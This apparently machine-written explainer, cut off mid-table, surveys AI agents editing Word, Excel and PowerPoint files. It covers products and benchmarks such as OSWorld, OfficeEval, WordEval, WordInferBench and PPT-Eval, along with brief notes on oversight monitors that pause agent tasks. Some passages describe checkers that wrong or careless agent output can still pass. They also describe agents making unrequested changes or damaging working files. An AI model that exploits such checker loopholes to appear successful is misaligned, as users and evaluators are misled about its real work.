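A customer can therefore have Claude edit the same budget through Copilot in Excel, Anthropic's add-in or Claude Cowork. Excel recalculates the totals in the first two, but Claude Cowork has to make sure they are recalculated if it changes the file with a script.

### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with computer use as one of its main selling points. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of organisations, and access for paying ChatGPT users and developers was due to follow within days. Employers have to turn the model on for their staff. Astra also works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can both edit documents with scripts and operate programs through the screen.

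OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model can send the user a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, Astra makes a sensible assumption about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. In a quarterly report, for example, it might choose a chart colour itself but wait to hear which of two conflicting revenue figures is correct. Codex also has an automatic check, Auto-review, that can refuse an action. Separate monitoring looks for unauthorised behaviour and can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed it. In OpenAI's programming interface for developers, the task stops instead of pausing.

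The launch included demonstrations and test results, which are different kinds of evidence. OpenAI showed reporters a video of someone giving a computer spoken instructions, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) called "seamless, albeit staged". The clips in OpenAI's announcement are edited excerpts, although the times shown are for the full runs. A clip like that shows that the agent succeeded at least once.

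Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works offline, compared with 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and notes that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. In the announcement, OpenAI also calls Astra its best model for following templates and laying out slides, but the benchmark score doesn't measure that directly.

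Hale (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had entered the market with an Excel plug-in (*SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*).

### Research and open systems

Microsoft researchers have also developed UFO, an open-source line of agents that is separate from Copilot. The first version, from 2024, operated Windows programs using screenshots and Windows accessibility information. UFO2 can also send commands directly to applications, using COM automation for Office. For example, it can apply a heading style in Word by command, and it clicks when no command exists. It can also work in a separate virtual desktop, so the agent and the user don't interfere with each other's use of the mouse. UFO3 adds support for tasks that span several devices.

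OpenCUA, from a team led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, is a family of models released with their training data and tools. The data includes more than 22,000 recordings of tasks people performed on Windows, macOS and Linux. The models take screenshots as input and return mouse and keyboard actions, so their edits appear in Word's normal undo list. An organisation can download the models and keep its documents on its own hardware, but it has to build the approval step and file access limits itself because the models include neither.

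The start-up Simular sells an agent named Sai and publishes an open-source system, Agent S. The third version of Agent S can write code as well as click, and it can attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. Repeated attempts work well for a presentation, because each one can start from a fresh copy of the file. They are much riskier if the task includes emailing the presentation to a client, who could receive a copy from each attempt.

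## How well do agents do short desktop tasks?

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 everyday computer tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop, such as highlighting the weekends in a calendar or restoring a slide panel that the user closed by accident. Most of the tasks came from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing them. LibreOffice accounts for 117 of the single-program tasks: 47 in Calc (spreadsheets), 47 in Impress (presentations) and 23 in Writer (documents). Another 101 tasks combine several programs. Many published scores cover only 361 tasks because XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lets testers leave out eight Google Drive tasks that may fail to start (*OSWorld* project page).

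The tasks are short. The students who provided the human baseline took a median of 112 seconds per task. According to Epoch AI, the median task needs at least six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. One unusually long task, grading multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

Thirty tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. A program that reported every task as impossible would therefore score about 8%. Every model that Xie and colleagues tested with screenshots alone scored lower.

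### One Calc task and its checker

One Calc task is to build a pivot table, a summary that the program generates from a list. The table should count how often each invoice number appears, and it should be on a new sheet named Sheet2. A copy of the task file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how the test runs:

1. A script downloads `Invoices.xlsx` to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after each attempt, and opens the file in Calc.
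2. The agent works until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps.
3. A second script brings the Calc window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that forgot to save can still pass.
4. The checker copies the workbook out of the virtual machine and compares it with a reference workbook.

Simplified, the instructions for the checker look like this:

```
function:   compare_table
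result:     Invoices.xlsx        (the agent's file)
expected:   8_Invoices_gt1.xlsx  (the reference)
rule:       pivot table on Sheet2 must match in
            row fields, column fields, filters, data fields
```

A typed list of correct counts would fail because it isn't a pivot table. But the rule checks only the pivot table, so an agent that accidentally recoloured the original sheet would still pass.

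Some checkers accept more than one result. One Writer task is to export a document as a PDF under the same name, but the instructions don't specify a folder. Its checker accepts a correct PDF on the desktop, in the documents or downloads folder, or in the user's home folder. OSWorld's guide to its task files explains how to list such alternatives.

### What the July 2025 repair changed

By mid-2025, AI companies and researchers had reported about 300 problems with the tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

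Some tasks went wrong during setup, before the agent started. In one, the agent has to insert a picture at the cursor in a Writer document. The setup script positioned the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times, which worked only if Writer had finished loading. The repaired setup waits for Writer to open. The lab also installed missing fonts, whose absence had caused formatting problems in Writer and Impress.

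Other fixes made the checkers more flexible. For example, one task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The lab decided to accept files whether or not the empty line is double-spaced too. Spreadsheet checkers now ignore some harmless formatting differences, such as a dollar sign, and can handle both calculated and typed values. These changes avoid failing a correct answer over a detail, but they may also let a typed 15 pass where a careful user would want a formula.

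The repair also changed who runs the tests. Developers had been testing agents on their own machines, and some had modified tasks to get higher scores. The lab now runs agents itself for a verified leaderboard, using up to 50 cloud machines at once. It also accepts detailed records from institutions it trusts, though.

The human baseline is still the 72.4% from the original study. Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic computer skills but were new to the programs. The students passed only about half of the tasks that took more than three minutes. They worked on the tasks before the repairs, and people would probably do somewhat better on the repaired versions, so an agent that scores just above 72.4% now may be no better than the students.

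### Scores from 2024 to August 2026

The first row below comes from Xie and colleagues. The others come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026.

| Date | Agent | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original tasks, 15 steps, accessibility tree |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 50 steps |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 150 steps, with code |
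| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 100 steps, with code, best of ten attempts |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 steps, with code, best of ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 100 steps |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 steps, with code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 steps |

Agents first passed the human baseline in December 2025, but only by making ten attempts and choosing the best. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% on a single attempt and 69.9% with ten. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent was the first to pass the baseline without repeated attempts, scoring 74.5% in February 2026.

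gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* puts that model, released in May, at 83.4%. The official board doesn't list it.

Some of the rise since 2024 comes from letting agents take more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 2024 agents were limited to 15, so the rise from 12% to 86% overstates how much the models themselves improved. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 scored more than three times as high as GPT-4 under the same 15-step limit.

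Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it use code. gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% after an update that fixed the zoom tool and let the model produce eight times as much output per turn.

Small differences between the top scores mean little because most entries come from a single run. Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4%, by about nine tasks. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so another run could easily shrink or reverse a lead of that size.

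In 2024, bad clicks were the most common problem, occurring in more than 75% of the 550 failures that Xie and colleagues examined. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes mistook column B in Calc for column C. Success also fell by 60–80% on tasks the agent usually handled fairly well when the researchers moved or shrank windows, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. XLANG Lab attributes much of the later progress of two openly documented model families, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, to training on recordings of people using computers.

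### Scores on the LibreOffice tasks

Office programs were among the hardest for the 2024 agents. The table shows the best result for each program, and each result came from a different model or input method.

| Program | Tasks | Best agent, 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 47 | 8.5% | 61.7% |
| Impress | 47 | 13.2% | 80.9% |
| Writer | 23 | 21.7% | 73.9% |
| All three | 117 | 8.6% | 71.8% |

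The figure for all three programs is lower than two of the others because no single agent was best at everything.

The leaderboard doesn't break scores down by program. But in the Baidu study described earlier, Kimi K2.6's screen-only score on the office tasks was 68.9, close to its leaderboard score of 73.1% for the whole benchmark. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed, but office tasks no longer appear to be much harder for agents than the rest. Kimi K2.6 is well behind the current leaders.

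### How many tasks need the screen, and how many are faulty

One reviewer at Epoch AI examined every task, and another checked a random sample. They concluded that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in a further 30%. For example, one spreadsheet task is to fill each blank cell in a range with the value above it. Once an agent has found out which file is open, it can do this with a few lines of Python.

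A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use menus and buttons well. The leaderboard lists Fable 5 as having no separate tool for running code, but it could still have used the mouse and keyboard to open a terminal and type a script.

Epoch AI also found many instructions ambiguous, and was surprised by how often interpreting them was the hardest part of a task. People who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task hopelessly unclear. Epoch AI doesn't give a count of ambiguous tasks, but treats the 28% of tasks that people failed as an upper limit on their share. The true share could be higher, because people can pass an ambiguous task by correctly guessing what the instruction means.

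About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the reference answer for a median price is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that gets the arithmetic right fails. In another, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the agent has to zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom has decreased, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%.

These errors leave little room for further progress on OSWorld. An agent that scores 90.2% fails about 35 of 361 tasks, roughly the number that Epoch AI considered seriously faulty. These may not be the same tasks, because some faulty ones are too easy to pass and the lab may have fixed others. But a rise from 90% to 95% could reflect better guesses about what the checkers accept as much as better computer use. XLANG Lab has since released OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI describes as a separate, harder benchmark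 of 108 long tasks.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because the tasks keep changing. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release altered most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had changed about another 10% since then. The lab, however, says that in the July release it mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only when necessary. Either way, agents tested before and after the release faced different tests.

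About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and its checker looks for specific elements on a Tripadvisor page. If the site changes its layout, the task may become impossible to pass. Office tasks are mostly safe from this because the files are stored locally. The task file for the pivot table, for instance, lists the chance of such a change as low.

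### From LibreOffice on Linux to Microsoft Office

OSWorld's main tasks use LibreOffice, whereas most people use Microsoft Office. Epoch AI doubts that this is a big problem, citing research in which training on a second operating system improved an agent's performance on the first. Developers may also focus on the more popular Microsoft programs, in which case OSWorld would underestimate how well agents handle Word and Excel.

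There is little direct evidence of how well agents do short tasks in Microsoft Office. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 tasks for Windows, 27 of which use a single Office program (Excel, Word or PowerPoint). They could reuse the checkers because LibreOffice and Microsoft Office both save .xlsx, .docx and .pptx files. GPT-4V scored 4.9% on Ubuntu and 2.6% on Windows, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two. The researchers took this as a sign that findings transfer well between the systems. However, 2.6% of 43 tasks is about one task, far too few to support that conclusion.

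How well OSWorld results transfer to Microsoft Office probably depends on how the agent works. A Python script that edits an .xlsx file is the same whether the task uses Calc or Excel, but an agent that clicks has to navigate Excel's ribbon instead of Calc's menus, and OSWorld's main tasks don't test that.

Microsoft researchers built a larger Windows benchmark in 2024, with 154 tasks. They extended OSWorld to Windows because it is the most common desktop system, with 73% of the market (*Windows Agent Arena*, 2024). The best agent completed 19.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% for a person working without help, according to the project's web page (Microsoft, *Windows Agent Arena*). The agent completed about a third of the browser, settings and video tasks but failed most of the office tasks.

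Later that year, *Agent S* (2024), the paper on the first version of Simular's system, used all 154 tasks to test how well its agent generalised to Windows. When XLANG Lab built OSWorld-Verified, it followed the arena's approach of running many tests at once in the cloud. The 19.5% score is now mainly of historical interest. The agent behind it used GPT-4V, which scored about 12% on OSWorld at the time. The best agents on OSWorld now score about seven times as much.

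## Can agents pass an office-skills exam and edit Word documents?

China's National Computer Rank Examination includes practical tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft researchers built the OfficeEval benchmark from 200 of these tasks, taken from a foundational and an advanced level of the exam. A program scores each task out of 100 points, using an average of about 36 criteria per task and 7,118 in total.

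The researchers use 60 points as a reference line, but it isn't a real pass mark for this test because the 200 tasks are only an extract from the exam. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 68.8 points, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 53.0. No model reached 40 when it had only one attempt at writing code.

### One exam task and one criterion

One Word task starts with a short news report about an online media forum. The candidate has to correct a repeated typo, format the title, change the paper size, add a watermark and set one paragraph in two columns. The candidate must also use a formula to add a column of row totals to the report's table, then sort the table by that column and set the row height to 0.6 cm. The task has 71 criteria: 35 for text, 22 for the table, 10 for page setup and 4 for document properties.

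To check the row height, the scoring program reads it from the table in the finished file and compares it with 0.6 cm. The criterion either passes or fails. Word stores row heights in twentieths of a point, so the correct number is 340. An agent that writes 17, the height in points, fails even though it understood the instruction. Word would then make each row just tall enough for its text, which might look fine.

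### Single attempts and coding agents

Every system in the study wrote code, and none used the screen. Seven models first made a single attempt. Each received the instructions, pictures of the pages and a list of files, and wrote one Python program with the usual file libraries, without being able to run it. Claude Code and Codex received only the exam paper and the files. They had an hour per task and could run and repair their code and use other tools, including COM automation.

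| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single attempt | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 |

The two best single-attempt scores are statistically indistinguishable. The next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 16.3, and the other four scored below 10.

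Solutions collected from exam candidates average 95.5 points under the same scoring program. The researchers inspected the lowest-scoring solutions and found that they had lost points for real mistakes, such as a wrong font size. Nearly all the points are therefore attainable, but 95.5 isn't a formal human baseline. People probably share the solutions they are happy with, so an average candidate in the exam room might do much worse.

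PowerPoint scores improved most with a coding agent. The researchers attribute this partly to COM automation, which offers animation settings that the PowerPoint file library often lacks. Claude Code gained less than one point in Word, and the researchers suggest this is because Word tasks depend on exact details that repairing code can't supply. That can't be the whole explanation, because Codex gained 27 points on the same tasks.

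The researchers also sorted the criteria by skill. This table shows the best single-attempt result for each one.

| Skill | Criteria | Best pass rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 771 | 59.1% | Opus 4.7 |
| Charts | 362 | 51.4% | GPT-5.5 |
| Document properties | 613 | 51.1% | Opus 4.7 |
| Data and formulas | 171 | 48.5% | GPT-5.5 |
| Text and formatting | 2,744 | 46.6% | Opus 4.7 |
| Layout and design | 1,253 | 39.8% | Opus 4.7 |
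| Graphics and media | 649 | 29.1% | GPT-5.5 |
| Animation | 555 | 26.7% | GPT-5.5 |

Animation is difficult because the instructions use the names people see in PowerPoint, such as "Emphasis/Spin". A person can pick the effect from a gallery in two or three clicks, but a program has to supply its internal name or number, which the task doesn't give.

The strongest models' low scores aren't due to the Chinese instructions. When the researchers translated the tasks into English, GPT-5.5's single-attempt score rose to 40.0 and Opus 4.7's fell to 34.7. Some weaker models gained 6 to 9 points. GPT-5.5's PowerPoint score rose from 23.2 to 40.8, probably because the English names of effects and styles are closer to the names that programs use. The exam papers may also have been in the models' training data, and it is unknown how this would have affected the scores.

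### Why agents lose points after the code runs

Only 61.5% of Opus 4.7's single-attempt programs ran successfully. With the coding agents, nearly all did, and the remaining errors were of a different kind. The researchers labelled the failed criteria by cause and weighted them by importance:

| Cause of lost credit | Opus 4.7, single attempt | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The code crashed | 51.8% | 7.9% |
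| Wrong Office-specific detail | 29.8% | 89.7% |
| Operation missing or misunderstood | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Other | 1.1% | none |

Excluding crashes, wrong Office-specific details account for 97.4% of Codex's weighted loss. The largest groups are properties in the wrong place in the file (25.8% of these errors by weight), wrong names or numbers for built-in options (22.4%), colours and themes (14.8%), and values or units (11.8%). In one of its single attempts, Opus 4.7 got every Excel formula right but lost 13 points for wrong chart settings. In another, it built a three-column footer by hand when the task called for Word's ready-made one.

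The 97.4% figure depends heavily on how the researchers labelled the errors. For Codex, they worked mainly from the scoring program's messages and the finished files. If an object existed but had a wrong property, they counted the error as a lack of Office knowledge. An agent that didn't know the code for dark red would therefore get the same label as one that overlooked the word "dark". The researchers acknowledge that they may have over-counted knowledge errors, and that some skipped operations may reflect gaps in a library.

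If missing knowledge is the problem, written guides should help. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 tasks on Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. With Anthropic's document skills, the pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 55.2% to 51.9%. The skills helped some weaker models more. Because they are general guides, a complete reference list of colour codes and animation numbers might do better.

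The harness made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools and no command line, 52.4% with a simple command-line harness and 64.8% in Codex without skills. Jiang and colleagues also found that agents often accepted a plausible-looking file without checking its formulas or structure. Some agents replaced structured objects with plain text.

Repeated repair can also make a document worse. On 23 of the 200 OfficeEval tasks, Codex scored below GPT-5.5's single attempt, sometimes because later changes damaged a document that had been working. The researchers don't report how many of the 23 involved such damage. Codex may have made a different mistake on some of them, and it could also have damaged documents in other tasks and still scored higher than GPT-5.5. An agent could limit this risk by saving a copy each time a check passes and restoring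 it if a later repair goes wrong. Documents can also lose content over many rounds of editing, which is a separate problem from damage within one task.

Besides being able to repair their code, the coding agents had more tools, more time and a different harness, so the comparison with single attempts doesn't show that repair caused the overall gain. Codex and Claude Code also differ in model and harness, and Codex took an average of 50 turns per task, compared with 23 for Claude Code.

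### Editing Word one command at a time

The exam tasks mix dozens of operations, so a low score doesn't show which ones an agent can do. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Word commands separately, using newer models. Of its 642 cases, 546 ask for a single edit, such as making the word "Target" bold. The other 96 combine several edits, such as inserting a column chart below a heading and then adding labels to its columns.

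Agents can use any method. The checker opens the finished file in Word and reads the properties of the relevant objects, so bullet characters typed at the start of each line don't count as a list. It also checks that selected parts of the document stayed the same. The table shows strict completion.

| System | Single edits | Combined edits | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
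| People (average of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% | 55.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.9% | 40.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Mini Agent with MiniMax M3 | 47.3% | 29.2% | 44.5% |

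Opus 5 scored above the human average, but the best of the three participants scored 88.3%. The participants first worked from memory and by browsing Word's menus. They could then look up instructions or ask a chatbot for an explanation and try again on a fresh copy. They had to make the edits themselves.

GPT-5.6 returned no file or an invalid one in 18.4% of all cases, which accounts for many of its failures. About 82% of its valid files passed. A user would notice a missing or invalid file immediately, but could more easily miss a wrong edit, such as an incorrect footnote format.

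Across the eight agents, tables (83.2%) and paragraphs (81.1%) had the highest average pass rates for single edits. Pictures had the lowest (44.9%), followed by Word's built-in SmartArt diagrams (50.7%) and page structure, such as headers and footers (53.8%).

Edits were most likely to interfere with each other when they affected the page layout. For example, changing how text wraps around a shape can alter the result of positioning it. Layout edits that agents could do correctly in isolation failed 28.1% of the time as part of a combined request, compared with 4.8% to 8.8% for other kinds of combination.

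Opus 5 failed 83 cases and returned a valid but incorrect document in 59 of them. In 23 of those 59, the requested object was there but had a wrong setting, which resembles the errors in OfficeEval. In one SmartArt case, Opus coloured the shape instead of the text inside it. Other failures would hardly matter to a user. For instance, Opus added an invisible character to sin *x* and ln *x* that didn't change how they looked.

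Park and colleagues compared the checker with the majority verdict of three people on 258 documents made by agents. The checker wrongly accepted 5 of the 91 documents that people had failed and wrongly rejected 28 of the 167 they had passed. It was stricter than people overall, so some scores in the table are probably a little low.

The test documents are artificial and contain little beyond what each edit needs. The score also doesn't account for how often people use each of the 231 commands, so an 87% pass rate doesn't mean Opus 5 would get 87% of everyday Word requests right.

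### Matching the formatting already in a document

People often ask for a new table to "look like the others" without listing every border and margin. WordInferBench tests whether an agent can work out the intended formatting from the rest of the document. Ding and colleagues took real Word documents from the web and reset one object in each, such as a heading or a table, to its default formatting. The agent has to restore the object's original formatting, which at least one other object of the same type in the document still has.

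Each of the 280 tasks comes with three kinds of instruction. The first lists every change, such as setting a picture's brightness to 0.85 and its contrast to 0.15. The second names an object to match, such as the picture on page 3. The third identifies only the object that needs fixing, so the agent has to review the document and decide what to change. The table gives strict completion for each kind.

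| System | Changes listed | Object to match named | Agent must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Code with GLM 5.2 | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

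Every agent did worst when it had to decide for itself, and so did people. Opus 4.6 did best when it had an object to match. Ding and colleagues suggest that copying properties with code may be easier than translating a long description into the right settings. But the two GPT models did better with a description than with an object to match, and nobody has established why.

To separate the causes of failure, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to choose an object to match without editing anything. It chose correctly 81.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for always picking the nearest object of the same type, but it passed only 25.7% of the full tasks. Choosing the wrong object therefore explains only some of the failures. When told which object to match, GPT-5.5 still passed only 43.6% of the tasks, and adding a list of the properties to change raised this to 45.4%.

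Tables had the lowest pass rates of the 13 object types, although they were among the easiest features in WordEval. The two benchmarks set different tasks. A WordEval case might involve merging two cells, while restoring a table in WordInferBench can involve the borders, shading, alignment and text of many cells, and one omission fails the task. On average, agents got column widths right only 28.8% of the time and cell margins 42.7%, compared with 65.5% for bold text.

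Some errors came from misunderstanding Word's commands. An agent that wanted a plain scatter chart used the number 74, which adds lines between the points, instead of −4169. Agents also confused the left indent shown to users with the `LeftIndent` property, which includes any hanging indent. A paragraph with a left indent of 1 cm and a hanging indent of 0.5 cm needs a `LeftIndent` of 1.5 cm. Other agents unzipped the file and changed its XML in ways that made Word reject the file or ignore the edit.

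Looking at the page doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of each document with the correct formatting and with the reset formatting, and a checklist of 81 properties. About 74% of the differences it reported were real, but it found only 35% of the real differences. It often missed changes in font, line spacing and paragraph spacing. An agent that checks its work only from a screenshot could easily miss them too.

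The scores in the table cover only the object the agent had to fix. In the separate check for unrequested changes, Opus 4.6 left the rest of the document unchanged in 90.6% of all attempts, while Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 62.7%. Missing or unreadable files may account for some of that gap, because the percentages include every task. When Opus 4.6 had to choose the formatting itself, it fixed the object in 40.7% of cases and passed the check on the rest of the document in 89.6%, so it may have done both in as few as 30% of cases.

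WordInferBench is also simpler than much real editing. Each task has one object to fix and an exact match elsewhere in the document. A real report may have three tables with slightly different formatting, and the agent has to decide which one to follow. The study didn't include Opus 5 or other newer models, which may do better.

### Finding what to format

An agent asked to "make all section titles bold" first has to decide which lines are section titles. Rao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *What to Format and How*, using 500 formatting tasks in Chinese and English. They concluded that accuracy depends mainly on finding the right parts of the document.

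General-purpose agents did poorly with the older models in the study, and neither working through the screen nor using code was consistently better. With GPT-5, the two agents that worked mainly through the screen got 13.8% and 16.9% of the formatting properties right, and two that used code got 12.3% and 4.5%. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the code-based agents did better, at 22.4% and 23.6%, compared with 1.2% and 8.4% for the screen-based ones.

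Rao and colleagues raised accuracy to 72.5% with GPT-5 and 80.4% with Gemini by separating the search from the editing. Their system first identifies the kinds of text, tables and images the request covers, then labels each matching part of the document, and then applies the changes. It reads back each result and retries up to three times if something is wrong.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Most of the rival systems were general tools, while the researchers designed theirs for exactly these tasks. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning. One of the code-based agents called GPT-5 only four times per task on average, so it may have stopped before finishing.

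### Reading Office files

An agent can also make a bad edit because it misread the document. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested reading separately from editing. They gave files to the public chat versions of three models and asked questions about the files. One part of the test has 902 questions about details such as table entries, headers, speaker notes and formulas. The table shows the share of required facts that the answers included.

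| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.5% | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 68.7% | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 61.0% | 64.9% |
| People | 78.6% | 45.9% | 68.3% |

In Shaik and colleagues' figures, only Claude beat the human readers in every program. GPT-5.5 was behind them on Word, and Gemini was behind them on Word and PowerPoint, although Shaik and colleagues write that all three systems beat the readers in every program. The human figures come from one reader per question, and the readers had general office skills but not necessarily the numerical expertise that many of the Excel questions required.

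GPT-5.5 scored low on Word partly because it missed information outside the main text. It got only 6% of the facts about hyperlinks right and 17% of those about fonts and headers. These results apply to the chat product, which may not pass all of a file's contents to the model. A coding agent can open the file and look up the font.

The other part of the test has 120 professional questions, such as forecasting revenue from a company's accounts. GPT-5.5 got 59.3% of the required facts right, Claude 56.8% and Gemini 45.7%. There is no human baseline for these questions. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to think barely changed its score, although the more expensive Pro version reached 63.1%.

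In one answer, a model had to divide a company's operating cash flow by its deferred revenue of $1.76 billion. It used a different figure, $16 billion, and got about $0.06 per dollar instead of $0.54. An agent could put the wrong number into a perfectly formatted report and pass every check in WordInferBench, which scores only formatting.

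## How well do agents edit PowerPoint slides?

A slide can have the right text, fonts and colours and still look bad, for example because a caption runs out of its box. Benchmarks for PowerPoint therefore have to assess appearance as well as content. *PPTC Benchmark*, from 2024, largely avoided assessing appearance by giving models a limited set of programming commands and checking the resulting file. GPT-4 got 75.1% of single requests right, but the commands didn't cover themes, animations or SmartArt diagrams. Newer benchmarks use real presentations and allow a wider range of edits.

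### The tasks in PPT-Eval

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 tasks across 12 presentations, whose subjects range from worms to aircraft. The agent uses PowerPoint for the web in a browser on a Linux machine. It starts each task with a fresh copy of the file and can take up to 30 steps.

| Level | Tasks | Effort for a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 51 | Up to 5 steps or 1 minute | Centre the title on slide 4 |
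| Medium | 39 | 5–10 steps or 2–5 minutes | Sort a table alphabetically by one of its columns |
| Hard | 30 | At least 10 steps or 5 minutes | Replace a diagram with a simpler flowchart |

Claude Sonnet 4 explored the files and proposed 471 tasks. Six people chose 120 and reworded almost a third of them. Some of the rewording favours agents that use the screen. One task was originally to change the lecture number in the title and the footers, and a script could have changed both. The final task covers only the title, because PowerPoint for the web can't edit the slide master that contained the footer.

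### How the rubric produces a score

Each task has its own rubric, arranged as a tree. Each branch ends in a single check that returns a score from 0 to 1, and each criterion higher up combines the scores below it. Some checks are scripts that read the file. Others use a vision model (an AI model that accepts images) to assess a screenshot, for instance whether a background now looks light blue.

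Critical checks cover what the user asked for. Non-critical checks cover tidiness and unnecessary changes. Where a criterion has both kinds below it, its score is:

```
parent = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))
```

If all the checks are of one kind, the score is their plain average.

One medium task is to add a purple box labelled "Proc 3" next to the existing process boxes on slide 8. Suppose the rubric has four critical checks (the box, its label, its colour and its position) and two non-critical checks (a tidy slide and no changes to other slides). An agent that puts the box in the wrong place and changes another slide has a critical average of 0.75 and a non-critical average of 0.5. Its score is 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.

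The rubric design comes from Mind2Web 2, a web research benchmark in which a criterion scores 0 if any critical check scores 0. Under that rule, the misplaced box would score 0. Under the new formula, an agent gets 0.70 if it does everything the user asked but fails every non-critical check, and 0 if it returns the file unchanged, because it then fails the critical checks. Strict completion requires a score of exactly 1, so one unnecessary change is enough to fail a task.

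Language models drafted the rubrics, but people had to correct more than 81% of them. One draft checked that a slide used a three-column layout but not that the text was in three columns.

To test the finished rubrics, the annotators made two to four versions of the edited file for each of 30 tasks, aiming for different levels of completion. Ranking the versions by rubric score and by intended level gave a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, about 88% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

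| Level the annotator aimed for | Expected score | Rubric score in that range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0, below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | 0.5 or more, below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 89% |

The rubrics are much better at recognising a finished task than at measuring progress on an unfinished one. In one case, an annotator deleted the images from a slide and added one of two text placeholders. The annotator considered this significant progress, but it scored 0.45 on the rubric. The annotators had also worked on the rubrics, so outsiders' judgements might match the rubric scores less closely. But the researchers fixed the faults they found before testing any agents.

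### People, code and the screen

The table shows strict completion, with the partial score in the last column. The figures for agents are averages of three runs.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, code | 80% | 63% | 30% | 62% | 81% |
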